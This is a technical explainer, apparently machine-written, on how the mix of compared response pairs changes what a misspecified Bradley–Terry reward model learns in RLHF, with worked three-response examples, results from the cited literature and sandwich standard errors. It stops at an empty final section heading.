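# How the choice of compared response pairs changes a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward model

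## Bradley–Terry reward models and what it means for them to be misspecified

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers usually turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which assumes that every response has one score and that the difference between two scores determines how often one response beats the other. If human choices don't follow that pattern, the model is misspecified, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce those choices. The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the judges saw and how often.

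### The three steps of RLHF

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) established the standard procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking (36 pairs for a ranking of nine). Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn more reward. The second and third steps can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's responses.

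The last step trains the policy (the reinforcement-learning term for a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs) to maximize reward minus a penalty, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy, which is the supervised model. Much of this method comes from an earlier OpenAI project. Its paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

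### Scores, gaps and the likelihood

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the score of response y. The Bradley–Terry model sets

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each get half the votes. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, the score gap is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the win rate p.

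Maximum likelihood chooses the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Suppose judges compare y with z a total of n_yz times and y wins a share p_yz of them. The log-likelihood is then

ℓ(r) = Σ n_yz [ p_yz log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (1 − p_yz) log σ(r(z) − r(y)) ],

where the sum runs over unordered pairs. Training a reward model means minimizing −ℓ, added up over prompts, with a network supplying the scores. The counts n_yz, taken as shares of the total, are the comparison distribution: how often each pair goes before a judge, whichever response wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the term in just this way, and in the formula the comparison distribution does only one thing, which is to weight each pair's term.

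The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' example responses averaged zero. In the last step of RLHF, the ideal policy gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*), so a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Errors in the differences between scores don't cancel, and dividing by a small β magnifies them. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.5 in the difference between two responses' scores changes their relative probability by a factor of e^5, or about 150.

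### Where the pairs come from

A pair is on-policy if both responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if at least one comes from elsewhere, such as an older checkpoint, another model or a human writer. Real datasets mix the two. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from supervised models, and some used responses from models already trained with PPO. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the person who wrote the post.

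Later recipes rely more on other models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 compared responses from two different models for every prompt, which makes every such pair off-policy. For some prompts they also edited the winner, adding a third response that ranked above both. The team ran six rounds of this and trained each round's reward model on all the preference data gathered so far. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open human-labeled dataset, also pairs responses from two different models per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, some from open human-labeled data and some that the team built. For the pairs it built, the team decided the winner in advance by having a weaker model write the good response and a stronger model write the bad one, for instance by answering a slightly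 off-topic version of the prompt.

Filtering also changes the mix of pairs. The Llama 3 team kept only the comparisons in which the annotator rated the winner "better" or "significantly better", which leaves fewer evenly matched pairs. This can shift the win rate within a pair too, because the filter removes a larger share of wins from a response that wins often but narrowly than from a rival that wins rarely but by a lot.

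The Llama 3 team wanted diverse responses, and the Nemotron team wanted pairs hard enough to be worth learning from. Both aims are sensible, but pursuing them also fixed a comparison distribution, and probably nobody thought of that as a choice about what the scores would mean.

### When no scores fit, and when the network cannot express them

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true choice probabilities. The true probability that y beats z is the share of the whole annotator population that would choose y, so a model can fail to match the vote shares in a small sample without being misspecified. Disagreement among annotators doesn't by itself make a model misspecified either. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model can represent that disagreement by giving the contested responses similar rewards.

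The model restricts how the win rates of different pairs relate. The score gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so log-odds must add along a chain. The win rates of A against B and of B against C therefore fix the win rate of A against C, which is the one-score rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, that the odds of y beating z must equal h(y)/h(z) for every pair, where h assigns one positive number to each response. This condition is demanding because nine responses have 36 pairwise win rates but only eight free score gaps.

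Pooled choices can violate Bradley–Terry even when each judge's choices obey it exactly. Suppose half the judges prefer X to Y with probability 0.9 and Y to Z with probability 0.9, and hence X to Z with probability 0.988, while the other half choose at random. The pooled win rates are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744, but a single score per response would require the last to be 0.845. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces such failures to hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This can be the judge's identity or the instruction the judge was following. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the combined data is not given the criterion used for each comparison. The paper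 also counts noisy judgment as hidden context. If each judge perceives a response's quality with some Gaussian error, each response still has a single underlying quality, but the curve from quality gap to win rate differs slightly from σ and the log-odds no longer add exactly.

A Bradley–Terry model can be misspecified because of how responses are paired. Judges may weigh different things depending on which responses they compare. For example, they may decide between near-copies on the few details that differ, a pattern that *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports in public chatbot votes. The model may also fail to fit pairs made by editing one response into another, like some of Llama 3's. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model always fits if the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, but an edited response depends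 on its original. This dependence is only a warning sign, because a model can still fit without independence.

Majority cycles are the extreme case of misspecification. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that annotators who are each consistent can produce a majority for X over Y, for Y over Z and for Z over X. Three annotators with the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY produce this cycle. No set of scores for X, Y and Z can match the direction of all three majorities.

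The other source of misspecification is a function-class gap, where people's choices follow Bradley–Terry with some true reward but the trained model cannot express that reward. For example, a reward model that can only score responses in proportion to their length cannot produce the true scores for a prompt on which people like the medium-length response best. Real networks are far more flexible, but they still score every response to every prompt with one shared set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the gap in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. They find that the gap persists with unlimited, noise-free data and that the result depends on how many comparisons each pair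 receives.

A developer can close a function-class gap by using a more expressive network, but that doesn't help when no scores fit the choices, because the network still gives each response a single score. A real reward model can easily have both problems.

### Three responses that no scores fit

Take three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt, with these true win rates:

| Pair | True win rate | Log-odds | Win rate implied by the other two pairs |
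|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.21 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.61 |
| A over C | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.93 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majority order is A, B, C with no cycle. But the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to about 2.60, which would mean A beats C 93% of the time, whereas the true figure is 70%. The last column repeats this calculation for each pair. The largest error is in the top row, where the one-score rule infers from the two pairs involving C that A beats B only 21% of the time, when A actually wins 60%.

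Ten annotators with fixed and consistent rankings can generate these numbers. Five rank the responses A > B > C, three B > C > A, one A > C > B, and one B > A > C. Six of the ten put A first and three put it last, while only one puts B last. A is more divisive and B more widely acceptable, but a single score per response cannot represent that difference.

### Noise, gaps in coverage, and a moving answer

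The choice of pairs affects a reward model in several ways, most of which have nothing to do with misspecification. The most familiar is sampling noise, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The standard error of the estimated log-odds between B and C is about 0.33 after 100 comparisons and about 0.03 after 10,000, so score gaps are poorly measured for pairs that judges rarely see. The pattern of pairs also matters. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity, roughly how tightly the comparisons link the responses, and show that their bound on the error in the score gaps grows as connectivity falls. In simulations with 16 responses, connectivity and accuracy both dropped when the losing responses were nearly all very weak or nearly all very strong. Their test on four public datasets is harder to interpret because the datasets also differ in subject matter. The dataset with the highest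 connectivity to the test set gave 78% accuracy, while one from the same source as the test set gave 82%.

Pairs that judges never see are a separate problem. Rawat stresses that comparisons identify reward differences only on the pairs they cover. If judges compare A with B but never see C, the votes don't constrain C's score, which then depends on what the network infers from other prompts. If they compare A with B and B with C, the fitted model links A to C through B and gives A a 0.93 probability of beating C, even though nobody voted on that pair. That estimate would be correct if Bradley–Terry held, but here it is badly off, and more votes on the same two pairs would not correct it.

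Suppose the judges now compare all three pairs and cast unlimited votes, so there is no sampling noise and no pair lacks data. If Bradley–Terry held, the comparison distribution would not affect the scores, because one set of scores would maximize every pair's term in the log-likelihood, however the terms were weighted. No such set exists for A, B and C. Improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the counts n_yz determine how much weight each pair gets. Pukdee and colleagues show that the scores converge to the projection target, which is the closest Bradley–Terry fit under the comparison distribution used. Two teams could therefore collect unlimited votes on every pair from the same judges, using the same three responses, and still get different scores. If one team compared A with B often and the other did so rarely enough, their scores would rank A and B in opposite orders.

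## What maximum likelihood converges to when no scores fit

The projection target is the Bradley–Terry fit closest to the true win rates, on average over the pairs that judges compare. The likelihood determines how to measure closeness and how to take the average.

### The expected loss as an average over pairs

Write w_ij for the share of all comparisons that put response i against response j, p_ij for the true probability that i wins, and q_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) for the probability that the scores predict. Divide the negative log-likelihood by the number of votes and let that number grow. The observed win rates approach the true ones, and the loss per vote approaches

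L(r) = Σ w_ij [ −p_ij log q_ij − (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij) ],

where the sum again runs over unordered pairs. The bracket for one pair splits into two parts:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the votes on the pair are, and the scores don't affect it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for a coin flip. If a coin lands heads with probability p and a forecaster announces q, the KL divergence is the average extra loss per flip compared with announcing p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the extra loss is 0.02 for a forecast of 50% and 0.19 for a forecast of 30%. Overconfidence adds more loss than an equal amount of underconfidence. For a 90% coin, a forecast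 of 99% adds 0.14, while a forecast of 81% adds only 0.03.

Adding up the pairs gives

L(r) = Σ w_ij H(p_ij) + Σ w_ij KL(p_ij‖q_ij).

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for Bradley–Terry training in general, averaging over prompts as well as pairs. The first sum doesn't depend on the scores, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the second sum. The scores that minimize it are the projection target. All the KL terms can reach zero together only if Bradley–Terry holds. Otherwise, the weights determine how error on one pair is traded off against error on another.

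The decomposition is a special case of the general theory that the economist Halbert White set out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Under suitable regularity conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Each vote records which pair the judge saw and which response won, but a Bradley–Terry model describes only which response won. The shares w_ij therefore cancel inside the logarithm in the KL divergence between the true and modeled distributions of votes, and remain only as weights on the pairs. White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, whether the estimator converges at all when the model is wrong. He also warns in his abstract that the limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", which matters here.

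### Fitted wins equal observed wins

Calculus gives a simpler description of the projection target. The derivative of one pair's loss with respect to its score gap is q − p, the predicted win rate minus the true one. At the minimum, these derivatives must cancel for each response, so

Σ_j w_ij (p_ij − q_ij) = 0 for every response i.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this condition to Stephen Fienberg (1979) and put it in terms of sport. Each team's expected number of wins under the fitted model must equal its actual number. The model can meet this condition and still be wrong about which opponents each team beat.

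With three responses the condition has an especially simple form. A's errors against B and C must cancel, and the same goes for B's errors and C's. Going around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, this means

w_AB (p_AB − q_AB) = w_BC (p_BC − q_BC) = w_CA (p_CA − q_CA).

The error on each pair is therefore inversely proportional to how often judges compare it. If judges compare one pair a tenth as often as another, the error on that pair is ten times as large in percentage points.

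The condition also implies that win rates can change to violate Bradley–Terry without moving the projection target, provided each response's weighted total of wins stays the same. Pukdee and colleagues used this property to test convergence on synthetic data. They started from win rates that followed a known reward, then perturbed them so that no scores would fit but the target would stay the same. They trained a small network on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons from each version. As the samples grew, the root-mean-square distance from the target fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the perturbed data and from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data. The average error in predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data but only to 6.6 on the perturbed data. The network therefore approached the same reward in both cases, even though that reward could not match the perturbed win rates.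 This supports the convergence result but doesn't test how the target moves, because the experiment was designed to keep it fixed.

### When the target exists and is unique

The projection target exists and is unique up to an added constant if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses, and every compared pair has a true win rate strictly between 0 and 1. With such win rates, the loss grows without limit as the score gap in any compared pair grows, so there is a minimum. The loss also curves upward in every compared pair's gap, with second derivative q(1 − q), so any two solutions must agree on all of those gaps. Because the comparisons link all the responses, those gaps determine the remaining ones.

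All of this still holds when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the three-annotator cycle from the previous section, every majority is two-thirds, and with equal weights X, Y and Z have the same score in the projection target. If judges compare X with Y and Y with Z equally often, but Z with X less often, X ranks first and Z last, even though Z usually beats X. The win rates are symmetric, so the order comes entirely from the comparison distribution.

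With finitely many votes, the requirement is stricter. However one divides the responses into two groups, some response in the first group must have beaten some response in the second. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, trace this condition to Ernst Zermelo (1929) and Lester Ford (1957). If it fails, one group has never lost to the other, and the likelihood never falls as that group's scores rise together. Butler and Whelan use chains of wins to determine the fitted probability that i beats j. If one chain leads from i to j and another leads back, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the probability is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, the votes do not determine the probability.

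Most preference datasets fail this condition on any single prompt. If a prompt has only one comparison, or one labeler's full ranking of nine responses, the top response has never lost. Scores stay finite in practice because the network shares its parameters across prompts and developers train it for a limited time. Unlimited votes on one prompt are therefore an idealization, and in real training, votes on many similar prompts have to substitute for them.

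### Three weightings of the same three responses

With equal weights on the three responses from the previous section, the errors around the cycle must all be the same size. An error of 0.1 lowers the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A from 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. One score per response fits these rates, with A and B tied at ln 4 = 1.39 above C. The other rows of the table come from solving the same equations numerically.

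| Shares of AB, BC, AC | A's score minus B's | A over B (true 60%) | B over C (true 90%) | A over C (true 70%) | Loss per vote | Part due to misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.028 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | +0.34 | 58% | 77% | 83% | 0.643 | 0.011 |
| 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | −0.88 | 29% | 87% | 73% | 0.492 | 0.014 |

When 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, the model is nearly right about that pair and about 13 percentage points off on each of the others. When only 5% are between A and B, the model is about 3 points off on the common pairs but gives A a 29% chance of beating B, although A wins 60% of the time. These differences have a large effect on a policy trained on the scores. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the penalty β is 0.1. The ideal policy then produces A about 30 times as often as B in the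 80% case, and B more than 6,000 times as often as A in the 5% case.

A scores above B exactly when w_AB is larger than the harmonic mean of the other two shares, 2·w_BC·w_AC/(w_BC + w_AC). If judges see BC and AC equally often, this means that more than a third of all comparisons must be between A and B. Whatever the weights, A's lead over B stays between −1.35, the value calculated from the two pairs involving C alone, and 0.41, the log-odds of A's true win rate against B.

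The training loss is a poor indicator of these problems. Misfit accounts for at most about 5% of the loss in the table, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the votes. A developer doesn't normally know how much of the loss is unavoidable, so an excess of 0.01 or 0.03 is hard to notice. Comparing losses between datasets would be misleading here, because the model that reverses the majority between A and B has the lowest loss. Its judges mostly saw the more lopsided pairs, whose outcomes are easier to predict.

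### The theorem of Munos and colleagues

The example uses weights chosen by hand. In RLHF, the weights usually depend on which responses a model tends to produce. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general result for the simplest such case, in which one policy π produces both responses in every pair, independently of each other. Judges then see y against z with a frequency proportional to π(y)π(z). Write r^π for the projection target under this sampling. Putting these weights into the first-order condition for y and dividing by π(y) gives

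Σ_z π(z) P(y beats z) = Σ_z π(z) σ(r^π(y) − r^π(z)).

This is their Proposition 2. For every response that π can produce, the fitted model predicts the correct average win rate against responses from π. Its predictions against individual responses can all be wrong, as long as the errors average to zero. The right-hand side rises with y's score, so the scores also rank responses by their average win rate against π.

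By their Theorem 2, if r^π gives the wrong win rate for some pair, y against y′, then there is another policy π′ that can produce exactly the same responses as π but has a different projection target.

The proof constructs a policy π′ that produces y′ with probability one half and otherwise samples from π. The average win rate of y against π′ is therefore half its average against π plus half its win rate against y′. This holds for both the real win rates and the ones r^π predicts. The real and predicted averages against π are equal by Proposition 2, but the real and predicted win rates against y′ differ by assumption, so r^π predicts the wrong average for y against π′. Proposition 2 also applies to π′, so the new target r^π′ must predict that average correctly. The two rewards must then disagree about the score gap between y and at least one other response, which means they differ by more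 than a constant.

In the running example, suppose π produces A, B and C equally often. The fit wrongly gives A and B the same score, so we take y = A and y′ = B. The new policy produces B two-thirds of the time and A and C one-sixth each. Judges now see AB, BC and AC in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1, and A's fitted score goes from tying B's to leading it by 0.22.

According to the more precise form of the theorem, the score gap between y and y′ changes, but the proof shows only that the gap between y and some response z does. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, that the reward depends on the policy.

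### What the theorem assumes

π and π′ can produce the same responses, so both eventually supply unlimited votes on every pair, and only the frequencies of the pairs differ. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on responses missing from the training data. For a language model, the line between new responses and new frequencies is blurry, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, while a real dataset contains only a minute fraction of the possible responses. The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and a finite dataset combines this effect with lack of coverage.

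The assumption of independent sampling from one policy is more restrictive. It excludes the Llama 3 pairs, which came from two different models or from editing a winner. With three responses, some policy yields any given set of positive shares. The shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 arise when a policy produces A and B 47% of the time each and C 6% of the time. The shares 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475 arise when it produces C 83% of the time and A and B equally often. With four responses, a policy has three free probabilities but the six pairs have five free shares, so most comparison distributions don't correspond to any single policy.

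A direct argument avoids the assumption. Let r be the projection target under any comparison distribution that links all the responses, and suppose r gives the wrong win rate for the pair y and z. If a team adds comparisons of y with z and scales down the original mix to make room, the loss on the original mix has zero gradient at r, but the loss on the added comparisons does not, because q differs from p for that pair. So r is no longer optimal. The new scores can't fit the original mix better than r, which was the best fit to it, so they must fit the pair y and z better. The score gap between y and z therefore changes, at least when a team can adjust the pairs directly.

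Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) give a general form of this result in *Models as Approximations II*. They call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the regressors, the input variables of a regression. For a Bradley–Terry model, the regressor is the pair shown to the judge. One of their lemmas then implies that the scores are the same under every suitable comparison distribution if and only if a single set of scores matches every pair's win rate. In a regression of homeless counts across Los Angeles census tracts, they also show a reversal much like A and B changing places. The coefficient on a tract's minority share was negative when they gave more weight to tracts with low minority shares and positive when they gave more weight to tracts with high ones.

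Munos and colleagues also assume unrestricted scores, so training can adjust each response's score independently. A network with shared parameters may not be able to do this, and its errors then have to cancel only in the combinations its parameters control.

Their theorem doesn't address the size of the change. For small shifts, one can get this by differentiating the first-order condition. If the shares move by Δw_ij, the scores move by Δr_i, where approximately

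Σ_j w_ij q_ij (1 − q_ij)(Δr_i − Δr_j) = Σ_j Δw_ij (p_ij − q_ij) for every i.

The right-hand side multiplies the shift in the weights by the misfit, so changing the weights barely moves a model that is nearly correct. In the example, starting from equal weights and moving one percentage point of the comparisons to AB, half from each of the other pairs, raises A's lead by about 0.014. The theorem also holds for a reward model whose predictions are off by a hundredth of a point, which is too little to matter, so its practical importance depends on how badly real votes break the one-score rule.

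Munos and colleagues use the result to argue for a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, this model learns the true win rate of each pair, regardless of how often judges see that pair. They acknowledge that an approximate model trained on finite data may still depend on how the pairs were sampled.

### Standard errors and what they are about

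If Bradley–Terry holds, the comparison distribution affects how precisely the scores are estimated, but not what they converge to. Bong and Rinaldo measure this precision with the information matrix, which describes how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the true scores. Each pair contributes its share of the comparisons times q(1 − q), so the contribution is largest for pairs that are compared often and evenly matched. Suppose the true win rates were 0.5 for A over B and 0.8 for each of them over C, which a single score per response can reproduce. All three weightings in the table would then converge to a tie between A and B. After 10,000 votes, the standard error of A's lead would be about 0.03 with equal weights, 0.02 with most comparisons on AB and 0.04 with few. A team that chose its pairs badly would therefore need more votes to reach the same precision.

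Misspecification breaks the usual formula for standard errors as well. That formula inverts the information matrix, which gives the right variance only if the curvature of the log-likelihood matches the actual variability of its slope from vote to vote. When the model is wrong, the two generally differ. White warns that the standard tests, such as the likelihood-ratio test, are then invalid. The remedy is to estimate the two quantities separately and combine them as

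variance ≈ H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the curvature, V is the variability of the slope and n is the number of votes (with one score held fixed, since only gaps matter). The name "sandwich" comes from V sitting between two copies of H⁻¹. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits the formula to Huber (1967) and notes earlier versions by Godambe and Cox, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives it in a page.

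In the Bradley–Terry model, the pair i and j contributes w_ij q_ij (1 − q_ij) to H and w_ij [p_ij (1 − p_ij) + (p_ij − q_ij)²] to V, and these are equal when p equals q. The squared error in V comes from chance variation in which pairs the judges see. If a random draw includes more AB comparisons than expected, the best fit to that draw is slightly different, even if the vote shares match their true probabilities exactly. Buja and colleagues identify this second source of variability for regression in general and show that it disappears when the fitted quantity is well specified. A team can also avoid it by fixing the number of comparisons for each pair in advance.

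The correction is minor in the third row of the table. After 10,000 votes, the standard error of A's lead is 0.047 by the usual formula and 0.049 by the sandwich, and chance variation in the pairs accounts for about a tenth of the sandwich variance. *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) cautions that in small samples, intervals from the sandwich can cover the projection target much less often than they should.

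Even a perfect sandwich interval is only for the projection target under the comparison distribution the team happened to use. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that the sandwich can give a more accurate variance for the estimator's limit but can't be used to determine whether that limit is the quantity the analyst wanted. A better estimator of the same target wouldn't solve this problem either. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), maximum likelihood already has the lowest possible error in large samples among estimators that are unbiased for this target.

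If two teams each collected 10,000 votes, one using the weights in the second row of the table and the other those in the third, the first would typically report that A leads B by 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.38. The second would typically report that B leads A by 0.88, with an interval from about 0.78 to 0.97. Both intervals correctly reflect sampling error, but collecting more votes with the same weights would only narrow them around two different answers.

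## The learned ranking as a win rate against the sampled responses

The two teams' conflicting scores have a simple interpretation if each team drew its pairs independently. Suppose a team samples both responses in every pair from one distribution μ, which gives each possible response to the prompt some probability. The fitted scores then rank responses by how often they beat a random draw from μ. This average is the win rate against the sample,

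W(y) = Σ_z μ(z) P(y beats z).

The ranking can change with μ because the opponents change.

### Why the scores follow the win rate

As the previous section showed, dividing the first-order condition for y by μ(y) gives Proposition 2 of Munos and colleagues, which in the present notation is

W(y) = g(r(y)), with g(s) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(s − r(z)).

The function g is the same for every response, and it increases because σ does, so y scores higher than y′ exactly when W(y) is larger than W(y′). As before, this requires unrestricted scores and holds only for responses that μ can produce.

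Sometimes both draws give the same response. Such a pair counts as half a win in W, and also on the fitted side because σ(0) = 1/2. The fit is therefore unaffected by the fact that judges never vote on these pairs, but a table of their votes can give a different ranking. Suppose μ produces A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. A wins 63% of its actual comparisons and B wins 78%, because B is never compared with itself and so is mostly compared with C. Yet A scores higher, since its win rate against the sample is 0.62 and B's is 0.61.

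When μ is uniform over a list of responses, W is the Borda count, up to scaling. In a Borda election, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. The ten annotators from the first section would give A 13 points, B 13 and C 4, which matches the tie between A and B under equal weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the uniform case in their Theorem 3.1 and credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results.

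Their version adds a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², to keep the scores finite. Under uniform sampling, this adds the same increasing term to g for every response, so the order doesn't change. With unequal probabilities, dividing by μ(y) makes the penalty stronger for rare responses, which can change the order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) avoids this by weighting each response's penalty as well, and proves that the scores then follow the weighted win rate.

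### How C's share orders A and B

In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. Subtracting the two win rates gives

W(A) − W(B) = 0.1 μ(A) + 0.1 μ(B) − 0.2 μ(C) = 0.1 − 0.3 μ(C).

A ranks first when C makes up less than a third of the samples, and B ranks first when C makes up more than a third. The split between A and B doesn't affect their order. In the table, μ produces A and B equally often.

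| C's share of samples | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.34 |
| 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| 83% | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.88 |

The first and last rows are the two lopsided weightings from the previous section. C itself is last under every μ.

The same subtraction works for any two responses:

W(y) − W(y′) = (μ(y) + μ(y′)) (P(y beats y′) − 1/2) + Σ μ(z) [P(y beats z) − P(y′ beats z)],

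where the sum runs over all the other responses. The first term reflects what judges think when they see y next to y′, and its weight is the combined probability of the two. For a language model writing paragraphs, that probability is tiny. Take a uniform sample of 1,000 responses in which y beats y′ 90% of the time. The direct contest contributes only 0.0008 to the difference, so y′ ranks higher if it does better than y against the other 998 by an average of just 0.08 percentage points. On long outputs, the order of two responses is almost entirely a matter of how each does against everything else.

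However, μ can't produce every order. If y does at least as well as y′ against every opponent, and better against some, no μ that gives every response positive probability will rank y′ higher. The order of two responses can reverse only if each does better than the other against some opponent. Here A does 10 percentage points better than B when the opponent is A or B, and 20 points worse when it is C.

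Some misspecified models therefore have a stable ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a simple kind of hidden context, in which a judge's utility for a response is the population average plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. They show that under uniform sampling and a mild condition on the noise, the learned order matches the order of average utilities. The result extends to any μ because, of any two responses, the one with the higher average utility does at least as well against every opponent. With the Gaussian perception errors from the first section, for example, the score gaps depend on μ but the order doesn't.

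A response that beats every other by a majority has a win rate above one half against the sample, and a response that loses to every other by a majority has a win rate below one half. So independent sampling can move a majority winner out of first place, as it does with A, but it can never rank a majority winner below a majority loser.

### Adding a copy of a response

With A, B and C sampled uniformly, A and B tie. Adding an exact copy of C to the list and sampling uniformly from the four raises C's combined share from one third to one half, and B's learned reward then exceeds A's by 0.24, although no judge's preferences have changed. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy goes from producing them equally often to producing B about 12 times as often as A. Copying B instead of C lowers C's share to one quarter and puts A first, so B falls behind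 A.

Procaccia and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. They describe each response by a vector of features, such as a text embedding, and assume that annotators' rewards change only gradually as the features change. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of responses and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one changes every original score by at most δ and gives the new response a score within δ of the existing one's. The requirement applies only to representative datasets, in which each pair's observed win rate equals the true one.

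Maximum likelihood with the penalty above fails this requirement (their Theorem 3.1). The proof uses three responses and three groups of annotators, each of which follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Before cloning, the Borda totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding a copy of c changes them to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for c, so b overtakes a. This population has a majority cycle, but the failure can also occur without one, as the example with A, B and C shows.

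A dataset is "representative" here when its win rates are accurate, even if nine-tenths of its responses are variants of C. Procaccia and colleagues exempt unrepresentative datasets because a change in scores may be justified there. If A has been compared with C only ten times and lost six by bad luck, ten votes between A and a copy of C are new evidence about A and C, which a method should not ignore. The definition is meant to isolate the score changes that come from reweighting alone.

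The exemption seems right in principle, but it covers most real preference data, where a pair often gets a single vote. Adding near-copies to such data both brings new evidence and shifts the weights, and a developer can't tell from the change in scores alone which caused it. Once every original pair has many votes, a copy adds almost no information but still shifts the weights as much as before.

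A small case study in the same paper is closer to practice. The team had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained one reward network on a dataset without added near-copies and another on a dataset with them. The highest-scoring topic was romance for the first network and art for the second. Both datasets were fairly large, so the team doesn't think noise explains the difference. However, the study used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the paper states explicitly that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data.

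*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes in passing that copying a response is equivalent to sampling it more often. Duplicates therefore do no harm if their combined sampling probability equals that of the original. Suppose a model produces C half the time, and someone splits C into two paraphrases that judges treat alike and that each appear a quarter of the time. Every win rate against the sample stays the same, and so do the scores. Duplicates are a problem when a team compiles a list of responses and gives each entry equal weight, because kinds of response with more entries then get more weight. Procaccia and colleagues propose an estimator that gives near-duplicates less weight.

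### Pairs drawn together

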